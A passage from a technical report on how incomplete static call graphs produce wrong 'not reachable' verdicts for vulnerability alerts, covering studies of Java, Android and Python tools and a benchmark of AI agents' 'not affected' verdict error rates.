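Helm and colleagues say that analysis usually starts from the main methods of an application or the public functions of a library. If an application uses only part of a library, the analyst can start from that part. Starting from every function that outside code might call, as Mir and colleagues did for Java packages, finds more real routes but also adds routes that a particular application never uses.

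A call graph built from too few entry points can omit almost all of the code that an app's developers wrote. Samhi and colleagues found that SootFX, one of the Android tools, started only from threads, which are parts of a program that run alongside each other. Its graphs contained 1% of the developers' methods, compared with 11–14% for most other tools that used the same algorithm.

An Android app has hundreds of entry points because the system and other frameworks can call into it in many places. In the median app, 697 of the methods that ran were not called from within the app. Across all the apps, the static tools missed about a third of these entry points, but these made up only a fifth of all the methods the tools missed. The rest were methods called, directly or indirectly, from an entry point.

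Smaller programs can have hidden starting points too. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski began their searches from functions named `main` and from code that runs when Python loads a file. This did not work for fabric, a tool for running commands on remote machines, because its package metadata names the entry point. The search reached only one of fabric's 81 functions, even on a call graph built by hand. Another program, autojump, starts from a script whose name does not end in `.py`, and the script was missing from both the automatic and the manual graph.

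An analyst can check for this kind of failure before trusting a verdict. If a tool reports that most of an application's own code is unreachable, it probably has a flawed call graph or is missing an entry point, since developers rarely ship a program that is mostly dead code.

### Unsound by design

Most tool builders know that their call graphs miss some real calls. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made unsound choices on purpose. They coined the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers all possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few difficult ones. A soundy tool for JavaScript might treat `eval` as doing nothing unless the tool can work out in advance the text it will run.

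They argue that this is a reasonable compromise. Tool builders know how to handle the difficult features soundly, by assuming that those features could do anything. But this adds so many spurious edges that the results become useless, and the analysis often becomes too slow to finish. They object that papers often mention the ignored features only in passing, so a casual reader may conclude that the analysis is sound. They ask researchers to name the features their analysis ignores and to measure how much this matters for the programs they study. They also point out that calling an analysis sound except for certain features doesn't help if nearly every real program uses those features.

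They also write that most uses of static analysis, including security analysis, can tolerate unsoundness. This is convincing for a tool that looks for bugs, since finding ten bugs and missing an eleventh still helps its users. It is less convincing for a tool that dismisses alerts, because people stop looking when it finds no path to the vulnerable code.

The request to name the features an analysis ignores is therefore more useful for a not-affected claim than the general defence of unsound tools. Reporting "not reachable, assuming that the program loads no plugins" instead of just "not reachable" gives a reviewer an assumption to check.

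Nine years later, Samhi and colleagues still found little of this openness. They write that papers usually include a standard sentence about soundness but don't acknowledge how large the problem is. They contacted the developers of the tools they had tested, and five replied. None was surprised by the missing methods, and they said they had not aimed for a sound and complete call graph.

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes CGRizz, a system that tries to trace automatically why static call graphs miss calls. CGRizz runs a Java program and looks for calls that happened but are missing from the static graph. An AI agent suggests why the analysis tool missed each one. CGRizz then checks the explanation by monitoring the program as it runs, writing a small test that reproduces the problem, and adding a warning to the analysis tool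 at the suspected place. It can only investigate missing calls that occurred in its runs.

### How much do the graphs miss?

Researchers usually measure recall by comparing the graph with a record of what happens when the program runs, or with a reference graph built by hand. The main studies differ in language, method and what they count, so their figures can't be used to rank tools.

| Study | Programs | Compared with | Share found by static analysis |
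|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, 2020 | 31 Java programs | Test runs | Median of 88.4% of methods |
| Samhi and colleagues, 2024 | Android apps from 2023 | Five minutes of random input | 39% of methods on average |
| Salis and colleagues, 2021 | Five Python projects | Graphs built by hand | 69.9% of calls |
| DyPyBench, 2024 | 39 Python projects | Recorded runs | 49% of calls |

Sui and colleagues used tests written by developers and tests generated by a program. When they switched on support for reflection and similar features, median recall rose to 93.5%, but the analysis became much slower. It ran out of time on 11 of the 31 programs, so the 93.5% covers only the other 20.

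Samhi and colleagues applied 13 static analysis tools to 1,000 apps. They ran each app on a simulated phone and recorded every method that executed. On average, the tools missed 61% of these methods. They missed some because seven of the tools read only an app's main code file. To compare the tools fairly, the researchers used the 126 apps that all 13 could process, which were probably among the simplest.

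In that comparison, the more precise algorithms missed more methods. The tool FlowDroid missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app with the CHA algorithm, 1,499 with RTA, and 1,965 with SPARK, which tracks values. Samhi and colleagues conclude that algorithms designed for precision are a poor choice for security work.

Sui and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that added precision has little effect on recall. The two results are probably compatible. Sui and colleagues started with an analysis that already tracked values and made it distinguish between different callers of the same method, whereas Samhi and colleagues compared value tracking with the much coarser CHA. If a framework creates an object where the tool cannot follow it, an analysis that tracks values finds no object at the call and draws no edge. CHA still draws one because it needs only the declared type. The Xerces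 result fits this explanation.

For Python, PyCG had a precision of about 99.2%, so nearly all the calls in its graphs were real, but it missed three in ten of the calls in the manual graphs. It did much better on small test programs that each exercise a language feature, missing no calls in 103 of 112. Helm and colleagues use this gap to argue that small tests are weak evidence of recall on real software, where one difficult feature may occur repeatedly. *CPyGraph* (2026), a newer Python tool, found every expected fact in its own test set but got the same score as PyCG, 103 out of 112, on PyCG's test set.

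*DyPyBench* (2024) presents 50 ready-to-run Python projects, compares PyCG's graphs with calls recorded during execution, and examines 97 of the differences by hand. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's summary, PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the recorded calls in the 39 projects compared, mostly because PyCG does not model calls on Python's built-in types, such as lists and text. Adding an item to a list rarely leads to a vulnerable library, so many of the missing calls are probably harmless here, and the 49% doesn't mean that half of PyCG's "not reachable" verdicts are wrong.

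Every comparison with recorded runs has a further weakness, because the runs show only part of what a program can do. Helm and colleagues prove how far this can distort the result. Suppose the runs cover a share *c* of all the calls the program can make from its entry points, and the static graph contains a share *r* of the recorded calls. The true recall then lies between

*r* × *c* and 1 − (1 − *r*) × *c*.

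If the runs cover 80% of the possible calls and the graph contains 90% of those recorded, the true recall is between 72% and 92%. If the runs cover only 10% and the graph contains 39% of those recorded, the true recall is between about 4% and 94%.

In the Android study, the random input triggered an average of only 8% of each app's methods, and Samhi and colleagues argue that the real problem must therefore be worse than they report. They are right about the number of missed methods, which can only grow as more code runs, but the 61% could rise or fall because the tools might do better or worse on the code that did not run.

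The formula also assumes that the runs begin at the same entry points as the static analysis. Helm and colleagues criticise studies that use a program's tests, because a test may call a function that the real application never uses. The static graph would correctly omit that function, but the study would count the omission as a miss. Sui and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the static analysis from the tests as well.

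### From missing calls to wrong verdicts

A call graph that contains 90% of the real calls may give the wrong verdict in more than 10% of cases, or in fewer. Suppose the only route to a vulnerable function has five calls, and each has a 90% chance of being in the graph, independently of the others. The chance that the whole route is in the graph is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At PyCG's 70%, the chance would be about 17%. Real programs often have several routes to a function, and the tool can report the function as reachable if any one of them is complete. In the Batik test, Doop's 0-CFA graph contained 30.0% of the recorded calls but 65.4% of the methods.

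The share of methods found is therefore closer to what a reader of a not-affected claim needs, but it is still not the false omission rate. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts concern reachable code and the tool raises no false alarms. If it finds 88.4% of reachable functions, as in the median Java program, it wrongly clears about 1.2 of the 10 reachable alerts and correctly clears the 90 unreachable ones, so about 1.3% of its "not reachable" verdicts are wrong. If it finds 39%, as in the Android study, it wrongly clears about six, and the rate rises to about 6%.

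A team that counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm needs a rate below 1%, so even the Java figure would be slightly too high. Some of the missed functions would not be exploitable, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. But vulnerable functions may be harder to find than ordinary ones, because serious flaws are common in code that loads plugins or rebuilds objects from stored data, and such code tends to use features that static tools handle badly.

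### Removing false paths

Developers need more precise graphs because a tool that reports nearly everything as reachable lets them dismiss few alerts. Utture, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, used machine learning to identify edges that are probably spurious and delete them from graphs that another tool had built. This reduced the share of false warnings from 73% to 23% in a tool that looks for the use of an empty reference, a common programming error.

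With this improvement, the share of spurious edges in the call graphs fell from 76% to 34%, but the share of real edges missing rose from 5% to 34%. A programmer looking for bugs may welcome that tradeoff, because the remaining warnings are much more likely to be worth reading. It is a bad tradeoff for a not-affected claim, because nearly seven times as many real calls are now missing.

Another approach is to keep the graph and check whether a run could follow the whole path. An ordinary search ignores the conditions under which calls happen. PyCG, for example, does not reason about conditionals or loops. Suppose that `main` calls `process` only when a setting equals "read", and `process` calls the vulnerable function only when the same setting equals "write". The graph contains a path, but no run can follow it unless the setting changes along the way. A tool can check for this by collecting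 the conditions on the path and giving them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them.

If they cannot, the tool can reasonably discard that path, provided it has modelled the program's behaviour correctly. If it missed another thread that changes the setting, it would discard a real path. The tool also has to rule out every other path before it can clear the function. The solver checks only paths already in the graph, so it cannot recover a call that is missing from it. In the ten-line program, a tool that recorded only direct calls would have no path to `archive.extract` for the solver to check, and it would still clear the library even though every run uses it.

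## How often does running the program contradict "not reachable"?

In the most direct test so far, running two small Python programs contradicted 92% and 79% of the "not reachable" verdicts on their functions. The researchers chose both programs because two call graphs gave different results for them, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical program. Earlier studies of Java and JavaScript found about 1% and 20%, but they examined vulnerability alerts rather than every function in a program.

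### A test that works in one direction

A function that runs is reachable, so any tool that labelled it unreachable was wrong. If the function doesn't run, the label may still be wrong, because a different input might have triggered it. Running a program therefore gives a lower bound on the number of wrong labels, but can never confirm a "not reachable" verdict.

Ponta, Plate and Sabetta (2018), in *Beyond Metadata*, show how much the result depends on the tests. They scanned a demonstration web application whose libraries contained 25 known vulnerabilities. The unit tests, which exercise small parts of a program separately, ran vulnerable code from three of them. Tests of the whole application then ran vulnerable code from eight more. The unit tests alone would not have contradicted a "not reachable" verdict on those eight. The tests also never ran a vulnerable piece of a file-upload library,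 although static analysis found a path to it.

Even so, execution is a better check than a second static call graph, which may lack the same calls as the first.

### What happened when the programs ran

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested asciinema, which records and replays terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains. They took the call graphs from Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, and searched them from each program's real entry point and some extra ones. The extra entry points could only make "not reachable" verdicts rarer.

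They then ran both programs and recorded which functions ran. Python runs a function's `def` line when it loads the file, so they counted a function only if a statement inside it ran. For asciinema, they used a test script written by the project's developers and added their own tests, such as uploading to a stand-in server and pausing a recording. Sublist3r has no such script, so they followed the instructions in its README and tried the remaining options.

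| Program and runs | Functions | "Not reachable" in Joern's graph | Of these, ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema, developers' script | 134 | 123 | 86 (70%) |
| asciinema, all runs | 134 | 123 | 113 (92%) |
| Sublist3r | 98 | 24 | 19 (79%) |

The researchers wrote their extra asciinema runs after seeing the verdicts, and aimed some at particular functions. That does not inflate the number of errors, since no input can make an unreachable function run. But some of the functions need special conditions, such as an installed notification program, so the 86 from the developers' script is the more cautious count. The Sublist3r count is probably too low because the program had no network access, so its searches failed and the code that handles successful results never ran.

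An analyst could have suspected that the asciinema graph was wrong without running anything, because it marked 92% of the program's own functions as unreachable. The Sublist3r graph looks much more plausible because it marked only 24 functions, about a quarter, as unreachable. But at least 19 of those 24 were reachable.

The researchers also searched both programs with Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns in code, and it reported six security findings. Joern's graph led to a "not reachable" verdict on five of them, all in asciinema. Three concerned code that might let an attacker run operating-system commands, and two concerned code that opens web addresses. All five were in functions that ran, two of them under the developers' script alone. A team that trusted the verdicts would not have looked at any of the five. Semgrep's findings are warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities, so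 the study does not show that anyone could attack asciinema through them.

Checking the verdicts against a call graph built by hand would have missed about half of the errors. PyCG, the Python tool described in the previous section, was evaluated against such graphs, which took an average of ten hours per project to build. The graph for asciinema agrees with 66 of the 123 "not reachable" verdicts, but 57 of those 66 functions ran. Part of the gap may be a matter of definition, because it is unclear whether the graphs were meant to include calls that Python makes implicitly. Implicit calls do not explain the gaps in the Sublist3r graph, which lacks 21 of the 87 direct calls that the researchers observed. All 21 are ordinary method calls. PyCG's recall of 69.9% was measured against the same set of graphs, so its true recall may be different.

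### Four missing calls and fifty wrong verdicts

A few missing calls account for nearly half of the wrong verdicts on asciinema. The program chooses its command in roughly this way:

```python
record_parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
play_parser.set_defaults(cmd=PlayCommand)
args = parser.parse_args()
command = args.cmd(args)
command.execute()
```

The first two lines associate each subcommand with a class. When a user types `asciinema rec`, the third line reads the command and stores the class `RecordCommand` in `args.cmd`. The fourth line creates an object from that class, and the fifth calls its `execute` method. This causes the same problem as the function table in the previous section, because the code calls whatever `args.cmd` holds instead of naming a class. Joern's graph has no edge from these lines to the recording command, so the search never reaches the code that does the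 recording.

Joern also missed another call on the same route. The recording command calls `recorder.record`, which has a parameter defined as `record=pty.record`. Unless the caller supplies a different function, the line `record(...)` runs `pty.record`, which contains one of the five security findings. Detecting the call to `pty.record` would not by itself have changed the verdict, because the search would still have stopped at the command dispatch.

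Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured the effect by restoring missing edges one at a time, each time choosing the edge that made the most additional functions reachable. The first three edges reconnected the playback and recording commands and made 27 functions reachable. The fourth, from `recorder.record` to `pty.record`, added 23. These four edges corrected 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. Correcting the other 63 took 46 more edges.

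Sublist3r has a similar weak point. Its `main` function lists classes, one for each search engine, and creates an object from each. Restoring a single edge from `main` to one of these classes corrected 11 of the 19 wrong verdicts, and restoring seven edges corrected all 19.

The number of missing edges of a given kind is a poor guide to how many functions they make look unreachable. In asciinema, 36 of the 73 missing edges led to functions that Python calls implicitly, such as the methods that run when a `with` block begins and ends, or a function that runs when code reads a property. Restoring all 36 made only 10 of the 113 functions reachable. Another 26 edges were calls in which a value determines which function runs, as in the command dispatch. Restoring only these made 67 functions reachable. Restoring both kinds made 101 reachable, because another 24 functions could be reached only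 when both kinds were restored.

The previous section's estimate for a five-call path assumed that calls go missing independently. Verdicts on different functions are not independent, because one missing call makes every function the program can reach only through it look unreachable. One wrong verdict is therefore good reason to doubt the verdicts on other functions behind the same call.

Some of Joern's gaps have causes that a reviewer would be unlikely to guess. The researchers wrote 27 small programs to test patterns that Joern had missed. Joern recognised the creation of an object if the class name began with a capital letter, but usually missed it if the name began with a lower-case letter, unless the file had imported the class by name. The newest release available in October 2026 failed to find at least one expected function in 18 of the 27 programs, compared with 17 for the older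 release used in the main study. Both releases gave the same "not reachable" verdicts on asciinema and Sublist3r.

### Answering "unknown"

A tool can return "unknown" instead of "reachable" or "not reachable" when its call graph looks incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski built this into SourceLens, their analysis program. An "unknown" verdict leaves the finding for someone to examine instead of suppressing it, as "not reachable" would.

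SourceLens first searches the graph as usual and never changes a "reachable" verdict. It changes "not reachable" to "unknown" if any of these signs is present:

- The function's name starts with an underscore, which in Python usually marks a private method or one that Python calls implicitly.
- The finding concerns a whole class and the search reached none of its methods, or the class has a name such as "plugin" or "adapter" that suggests a framework may call it.
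- The graph has no calls to or from the function.
- The function's file has fewer than one call edge for every two functions.
- The whole graph has fewer than one call edge for every 20 functions.

This rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown", and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Without the underscore test, it would have changed only 14 in asciinema and none in Sublist3r. The rule changed none of the verdicts on the five security findings.

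The rule failed on those findings because all its tests except the last examine only the function and its surroundings, and the last test never applied. The functions behind asciinema's command dispatch have ordinary names, the graph contains other calls to or from them, and their files have many edges, but the missing call is several steps earlier. Matching calls by method name would probably reach more of this code, but it would also add false paths, and the researchers did not measure how many.

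The verdicts that remained "not reachable" were hardly more reliable than before. In asciinema, the rule also changed three of the ten verdicts that no run had contradicted. Of the 58 "not reachable" verdicts left, 51 were wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts fell only from 92% to 88%. In Sublist3r, four of the remaining seven were wrong, down from 19 of 24.

A useful rule must also leave correct verdicts alone, since a tool could avoid every wrong "not reachable" by always answering "unknown". The rule changed a larger share of the contradicted verdicts than of the uncontradicted ones, which is mildly encouraging. But the two programs had only 15 uncontradicted verdicts, and some of those functions may be reachable too, so the researchers conclude that they cannot measure whether the rule separates wrong verdicts from right ones.

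For libraries, the rule cannot separate correct "not reachable" verdicts from wrong ones. If every public function is an entry point, only functions whose names start with an underscore can be unreachable, and the rule changes all of those verdicts to "unknown". On one collection of Python packages with known vulnerabilities, it changed all 5,322 "not reachable" verdicts. The researchers had designed the signs the rule uses around two wrong verdicts from this same collection, so correcting those two is not independent evidence that the rule works.

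### What the earlier percentages measure

asciinema and Sublist3r come from a set of five projects with hand-built call graphs. The researchers left out one project whose hand-built graph agreed with all 23 of Joern's "not reachable" verdicts, partly because running it would have required trained models and datasets. The other two did not fit their way of choosing entry points. The results therefore show that a widely used tool can be wrong about most of its negative verdicts on a program, but not how often this happens in Python generally.

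Earlier studies examined more software, but their percentages are shares of different things. Ponta and colleagues describe Vulas, a Java tool that later became Eclipse Steady. It records which functions run during tests, then starts a static search from them. In the demonstration application, a search from the application's own code could not reach the web framework Struts, because Struts calls the application rather than being called by it. But the Struts method `wrapRequest` ran during the tests, and a search from there took only two calls to reach a method involved in CVE-2017-5638, the flaw attackers used in the 2017 Equifax breach.

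SAP scanned about 500 of its applications with this tool and found 390 pairs of an application and a vulnerability in which the vulnerable code was reachable. In 32 of these pairs, only the combination of tests and static analysis found the path. Ponta and colleagues give this share as 7.9%, although 32 of 390 is 8.2%. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite 11.7% from a later study of the same tool. Both percentages are shares of the reachable cases the tool found, not of its "not reachable" verdicts. They also leave out any case that static analysis missed but the tests revealed directly, so static analysis alone may have missed considerably more.

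*A comparative study of vulnerability reporting by software composition analysis tools* (Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams, 2021) tested Steady on OpenMRS, a large medical records system. Steady raised 2,489 alerts. Its static analysis found a path to the vulnerable code in 54 of them, and unit tests ran the vulnerable code in 41. Only 13 alerts were in both groups, so static analysis had missed 28 of the 41. In 11 of those 28, it had reported that OpenMRS did not use the library at all.

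Those 28 alerts are 68% of the cases in which vulnerable code ran, but only 1.1% of the 2,435 alerts for which static analysis found no path. The 1.1% may be far too low, because the tests covered only about 20% of the code. But a test may call a function that the installed system never uses, so some of the 28 may not be real mistakes. Steady also repeats alerts for the same vulnerability across OpenMRS's many component projects, so the 28 may represent fewer distinct errors.

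*SōjiTantei* (Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues, 2021) compared a JavaScript tool of the same name with an earlier manual study of 60 projects. The manual study had found that 21 projects called the vulnerable function. The tool missed 10 of those 21, a false negative rate of 0.476, mostly or entirely because it could not read calls written in newer JavaScript syntax. It reported 49 projects as "clean", so about 20% of its "clean" verdicts (10 of 49) were wrong. The manual study may also have missed some calls.

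The table gives both shares where the published counts allow it.

| Software | Compared with | Reachable cases that static analysis missed | "Not reachable" verdicts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema (Python) | Program runs | 113 of 124 (91%) | 113 of 123 (92%) |
| Sublist3r (Python) | Program runs | 19 of 70 (27%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| OpenMRS (Java) | Unit tests | 28 of 41 (68%) | 28 of 2,435 (1.1%) |
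| 60 npm projects (JavaScript) | Manual study | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| SAP applications (Java) | Tests plus static search | At least 32 of 390 (8%) | Not reported |

Joern missed a smaller share of the reachable cases in Sublist3r than SōjiTantei did in its 60 projects, but a much larger share of Joern's "not reachable" verdicts were wrong. The main reason is that a program uses most of its own functions, so few can be correctly labelled unreachable. Most projects never call the vulnerable function in a library, so even a poor tool is usually right to clear them. Neither 79% nor 92% is therefore a good estimate of the share of cleared alerts in a vulnerability queue that are real.

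The asciinema result still matters for such a queue, because any path to a library must pass through the program's own code. If one of the 113 wrongly cleared functions contained the only call to a vulnerable library, the tool would have cleared the library too.

### Finding the missing calls

A team that knows where its call graph is incomplete can fill the gap or treat the verdicts that depend on it as unknown. Researchers published two ways to find such gaps in 2026, both for Java.

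Zhong and colleagues' method needs no test runs. It looks for contradictions, which are calls that appear in a supposedly more precise graph but not in the coarser one.

For example, the framework SootUp should find no more calls with rapid type analysis (RTA) than with the coarser class hierarchy analysis (CHA). The two sets of graphs were 95.8% alike, but the comparison produced six contradictions. SootUp's RTA followed calls to unnamed functions, while its CHA, supposedly the safer analysis, ignored them and so missed real calls.

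A tool's settings can matter more than its algorithm. In the WALA framework, switching on a feature that distinguishes objects by where the program creates them added many calls to the graph and produced 516 contradictions. The feature should only make the graph more precise, but switching it on also activated code that guesses the targets of reflective calls. Someone who reads only that a team "used WALA" therefore does not know which calls its graph could contain.

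Across all the comparisons, about 45% of the contradictions involved code that Java runs when it first loads a class, about 30% involved unnamed functions and similar dynamic calls, and about 15% involved reflection. These shares come from about 125 small test programs, each built around particular language features, so real applications may have a different mix. Some contradictions reflect deliberate choices about which code to include. The method lists places to investigate, but a person or another tool still has to work out which graph is wrong at each one.

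Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, tested CGRizz, which uses an AI agent to trace missing calls, on the Java frameworks WALA, OPAL and Soot. They compared static graphs with recorded runs and found 1,459 missing calls. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, traced 151 of them individually, taking about 30 minutes each on average. They checked all 151 explanations by hand and judged every one correct.

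The explanations are more specific than "the program uses reflection". In one example, a program stores a class's name in a variable and loads the class using that variable. OPAL can follow the call if the name is written directly in it, but not if the name comes from a variable. The agent found the line in OPAL's source code where the analysis stops following the call, and CGRizz added a warning there.

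The agent's first explanation was sometimes wrong. In one case, WALA missed a call on a list, and the agent attributed this to reflection. When CGRizz monitored the running program, the evidence did not fit that explanation. The agent then traced the problem to an earlier step, in which the program stored data in a map that WALA does not model. CGRizz made the agent revise its report in this way in 29 of the 151 cases, so the perfect score depended on the checks as well as on the agent.

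CGRizz assigned another 1,227 missing calls to causes it had already confirmed, and left the remaining 81 unexplained. The researchers reanalysed 100 of the 1,227 from scratch and found that CGRizz had assigned the right cause to 86. They sent 12 reports to the frameworks' developers, who confirmed seven of the problems. Soot's developers fixed three.

The added warnings are the most useful part for someone deciding whether to trust a "not reachable" verdict, because they also work on new programs without test runs. They would cover an estimated 74% to 92% of the missing calls in programs that CGRizz had not seen, depending on the framework. When the modified frameworks were tried on eight new programs, the warnings identified 23 of the 29 causes that CGRizz had found. But the training programs have to be realistic, because causes learned only from small test programs matched just 2.9% of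 the missing calls in real applications.

This kind of warning appears where the analysis cannot follow a call, even if the vulnerable function is many calls later. Such warnings could help with cases like asciinema's command dispatch, where the SourceLens rule examined the wrong part of the program. Nobody has yet tested the idea on Python or used the warnings to change verdicts.

It is also unclear how many warnings are false alarms. Rafieian and colleagues chose not to report this, because a warning may point to a real call that did not happen in their runs. They did find that some warnings appear too readily, for instance whenever the analysis cannot tell what kind of object a variable holds. If most programs trigger at least one warning, a team that answers "unknown" whenever it sees a warning can dismiss very few alerts.

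## How often are AI agents wrong when they say "not affected"?

In a September 2026 test on 75 real cases, about 5% of the "not affected" verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 were wrong, as were about 10% of those from GPT-5.5. Other tests of agents that dismiss security alerts have found error rates from zero to over 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the share of alerts that were real. The kind of flaw and the agent's setup also matter.

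### The 75 cases

Shi and colleagues built VEX-Bench from the 100 most popular GitHub projects with permissive licences. They looked for proposed code changes that named a CVE and altered a dependency file, which showed that the project used the library. Five annotators judged the cases, spending about 30 minutes on each. The final set has 75 cases from 35 projects written in Go, Java and Python. The project was affected in 22 cases (29.3%), and the vulnerable code was unreachable in another 38. In the remaining 15, the code was absent, or an attack needed a setting or an environment that the project did not provide.

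The annotators labelled the cases carefully, but some labels are open to dispute. After the annotators had agreed on their criteria, a second annotator reviewed each new label and confirmed 88.3% unchanged. They settled the rest by discussion. GPT-5.5's verdicts differed from the final labels in 10.7% of cases, about as often as a single expert's first judgement did. This comparison is rough because some of the experts' corrections may have changed the reason but not the verdict.

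### Nine models, three runs each

Shi and colleagues tested nine models released between February and April 2026. Four came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other five were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, and had ten minutes per case. GPT-5.5 typically took under three minutes and cost about $1.08 per case, while Claude Opus 4.6 typically took under two minutes and cost about $0.60.

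The published results include accuracy, precision and recall, but not the false omission rate, the share of "not affected" verdicts that are wrong, though it can be estimated. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 72.7%, so in an average run it caught 16 of the 22 affected cases and missed six. Its precision was 88.7%, so it reported about 18 cases as affected, two of them wrongly. The other 57 verdicts were "not affected", and six of those, or 10.5%, were wrong.

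Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate overall but missed only about 2.7 affected cases per run. It judged about 50 cases "not affected", so roughly 5% of those verdicts were wrong. The table gives the same estimate for all nine models.

| Model | Accuracy | Affected cases missed, of 22 | "Not affected" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 6.0 | about 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 2.7 | about 5% |
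| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 7.0 | about 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 7.0 | about 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 10.3 | about 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 5.3 | about 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 7.3 | about 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 13.0 | about 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 10.0 | about 17% |

These figures are approximations based on averages over three runs. Shi and colleagues also counted a run as an error if it timed out or gave an answer outside their list, such as "uncertain", so a few of the misses may not have been "not affected" verdicts. This matters most for MiniMax-M2.7, which timed out in 12% of its runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never timed out.

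Accuracy is a poor guide to how much to trust a "not affected" verdict. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 made almost the same number of mistakes per run, eight and about 8.7, but six of GPT-5.5's were missed vulnerabilities and six of Claude's were false alarms. Claude tended to report a real risk whenever a vulnerable library was present, even if the project never reached the faulty code. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had nearly equal accuracy, but GPT-5.4 mini missed twice as many affected cases. MiniMax-M2.7's accuracy was 71.1%, barely above the 70.7% an agent would get by answering "not affected" every time.

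With only 22 affected cases, the differences between the best models are uncertain. GPT-5.5's recall varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, or two cases. Even ignoring that variation, the 95% confidence interval for its recall of 16 out of 22 is about 52% to 87%, which overlaps with Claude Opus 4.6's interval of about 68% to 96%. The evidence that Claude misses fewer affected systems than GPT-5.5 is therefore only suggestive.

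Shi and colleagues also found that four of the agents did better, on average, on Go projects than on Python projects. Their average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 81.3% on Go and 71.3% on Python. The researchers suggest that Python projects often specify their dependencies loosely, which makes it harder to tell what is installed.

### What ordinary scanners do on the same cases

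Ordinary scanners mostly make the opposite mistake of flagging systems that are not affected. Shi and colleagues ran two popular scanners, OSV-Scanner and Trivy, and counted a case as "not affected" if the scanner did not report the CVE. Precision was 27.4% for OSV-Scanner and 26.0% for Trivy, so nearly three in four alerts from each were false.

The lack of a scanner alert did not reliably mean that a project was unaffected either. By the published rates, OSV-Scanner raised no alert in 13 cases, five of which were affected, and Trivy raised none in 25, nine of which were affected. In both sets, the share of affected cases was higher than in the benchmark as a whole. OSV-Scanner failed to analyse five projects and Trivy failed to analyse three, which may explain some or all of OSV-Scanner's misses and some of Trivy's. A team that gets an empty scan report therefore needs to know whether the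 scan worked.

Shi and colleagues also tried two tools that check whether the program can reach the vulnerable function. They used only the 30 Go cases, because reliable lists of vulnerable functions exist only for Go. OSV-Scanner's reachability mode cleared nine cases and was wrong about one of them (11%), which is close to GPT-5.5's rate. It left the other 21 cases for someone to examine, and 15 of those were harmless. The other tool, govulncheck, has to build the project first and finished only 19 of the 30 cases.

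The agents' main advantage is therefore that they clear many more harmless cases. GPT-5.5 correctly cleared 51 of the 53 in the full benchmark. About 70% of the reachability tools' false alarms were cases that the experts had labelled unreachable, meaning that the function was in the call graph but no path to it was feasible.

### A right verdict with the wrong reason

An agent can correctly say "not affected" for the wrong reason, so Shi and colleagues also scored the reason. When both the verdict and the reason had to be right, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 78.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 88.4% to 76.4%. GPT-5.4 mini's fell the most, from 82.2% to 66.7%.

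About 43 of GPT-5.5's 57 negative verdicts matched the experts on both the verdict and the reason. Another eight had the right verdict but a different reason, and six were wrong.

Some of those eight were probably reasonable answers. GPT-5.5 often reported that an attack would need a non-default setting when the experts had labelled the code unreachable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five such cases and found that both explanations fitted four of them. By default the program had no active path to the vulnerable code, but someone could create one by changing a setting. The benchmark accepts only one reason per case, and its rules give "unreachable" priority when both apply.

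The difference still matters in practice, because a verdict that relies on a setting to block the path may fail as soon as an operator changes that setting, as with MongoDB's list of compressors, while one based on code that is unreachable whatever the settings holds until the code changes. In the four ambiguous cases, GPT-5.5's answer may have been the more useful warning.

The early NVIDIA system had a wider gap. ZeMicheal and colleagues tested it in 2024 with Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 35 CVEs in one software container. Its verdict matched the human analysts' in 75.7% of cases, but its reason matched in only 54.0%. When it reported a system as vulnerable, it was right 92.9% of the time, but any counts that match the percentages imply that at least a third of its "not exploitable" verdicts were wrong. The percentages fit 37 cases better than the stated 35.

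### How the rate changes when few alerts are real

Many real queues contain a smaller share of affected systems than VEX-Bench, which lowers the false omission rate, as in the invented queue of 100 alerts. Let π be the share of alerts that are real, *R* the agent's recall and *F* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly reports as affected. Then

false omission rate = π(1 − *R*) / [π(1 − *R*) + (1 − π)(1 − *F*)].

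The numerator is the share of all alerts that are real but that the agent misses. The denominator is that share plus the share of all alerts that the agent correctly clears. For GPT-5.5, *R* is 72.7% and *F* is 3.8% (2 of 53). For Claude Opus 4.6, *R* is 87.9% and *F* is about 11.3%.

| Share of alerts that are real | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 29.3% (VEX-Bench) | 10.5% | 5% |
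| 10% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

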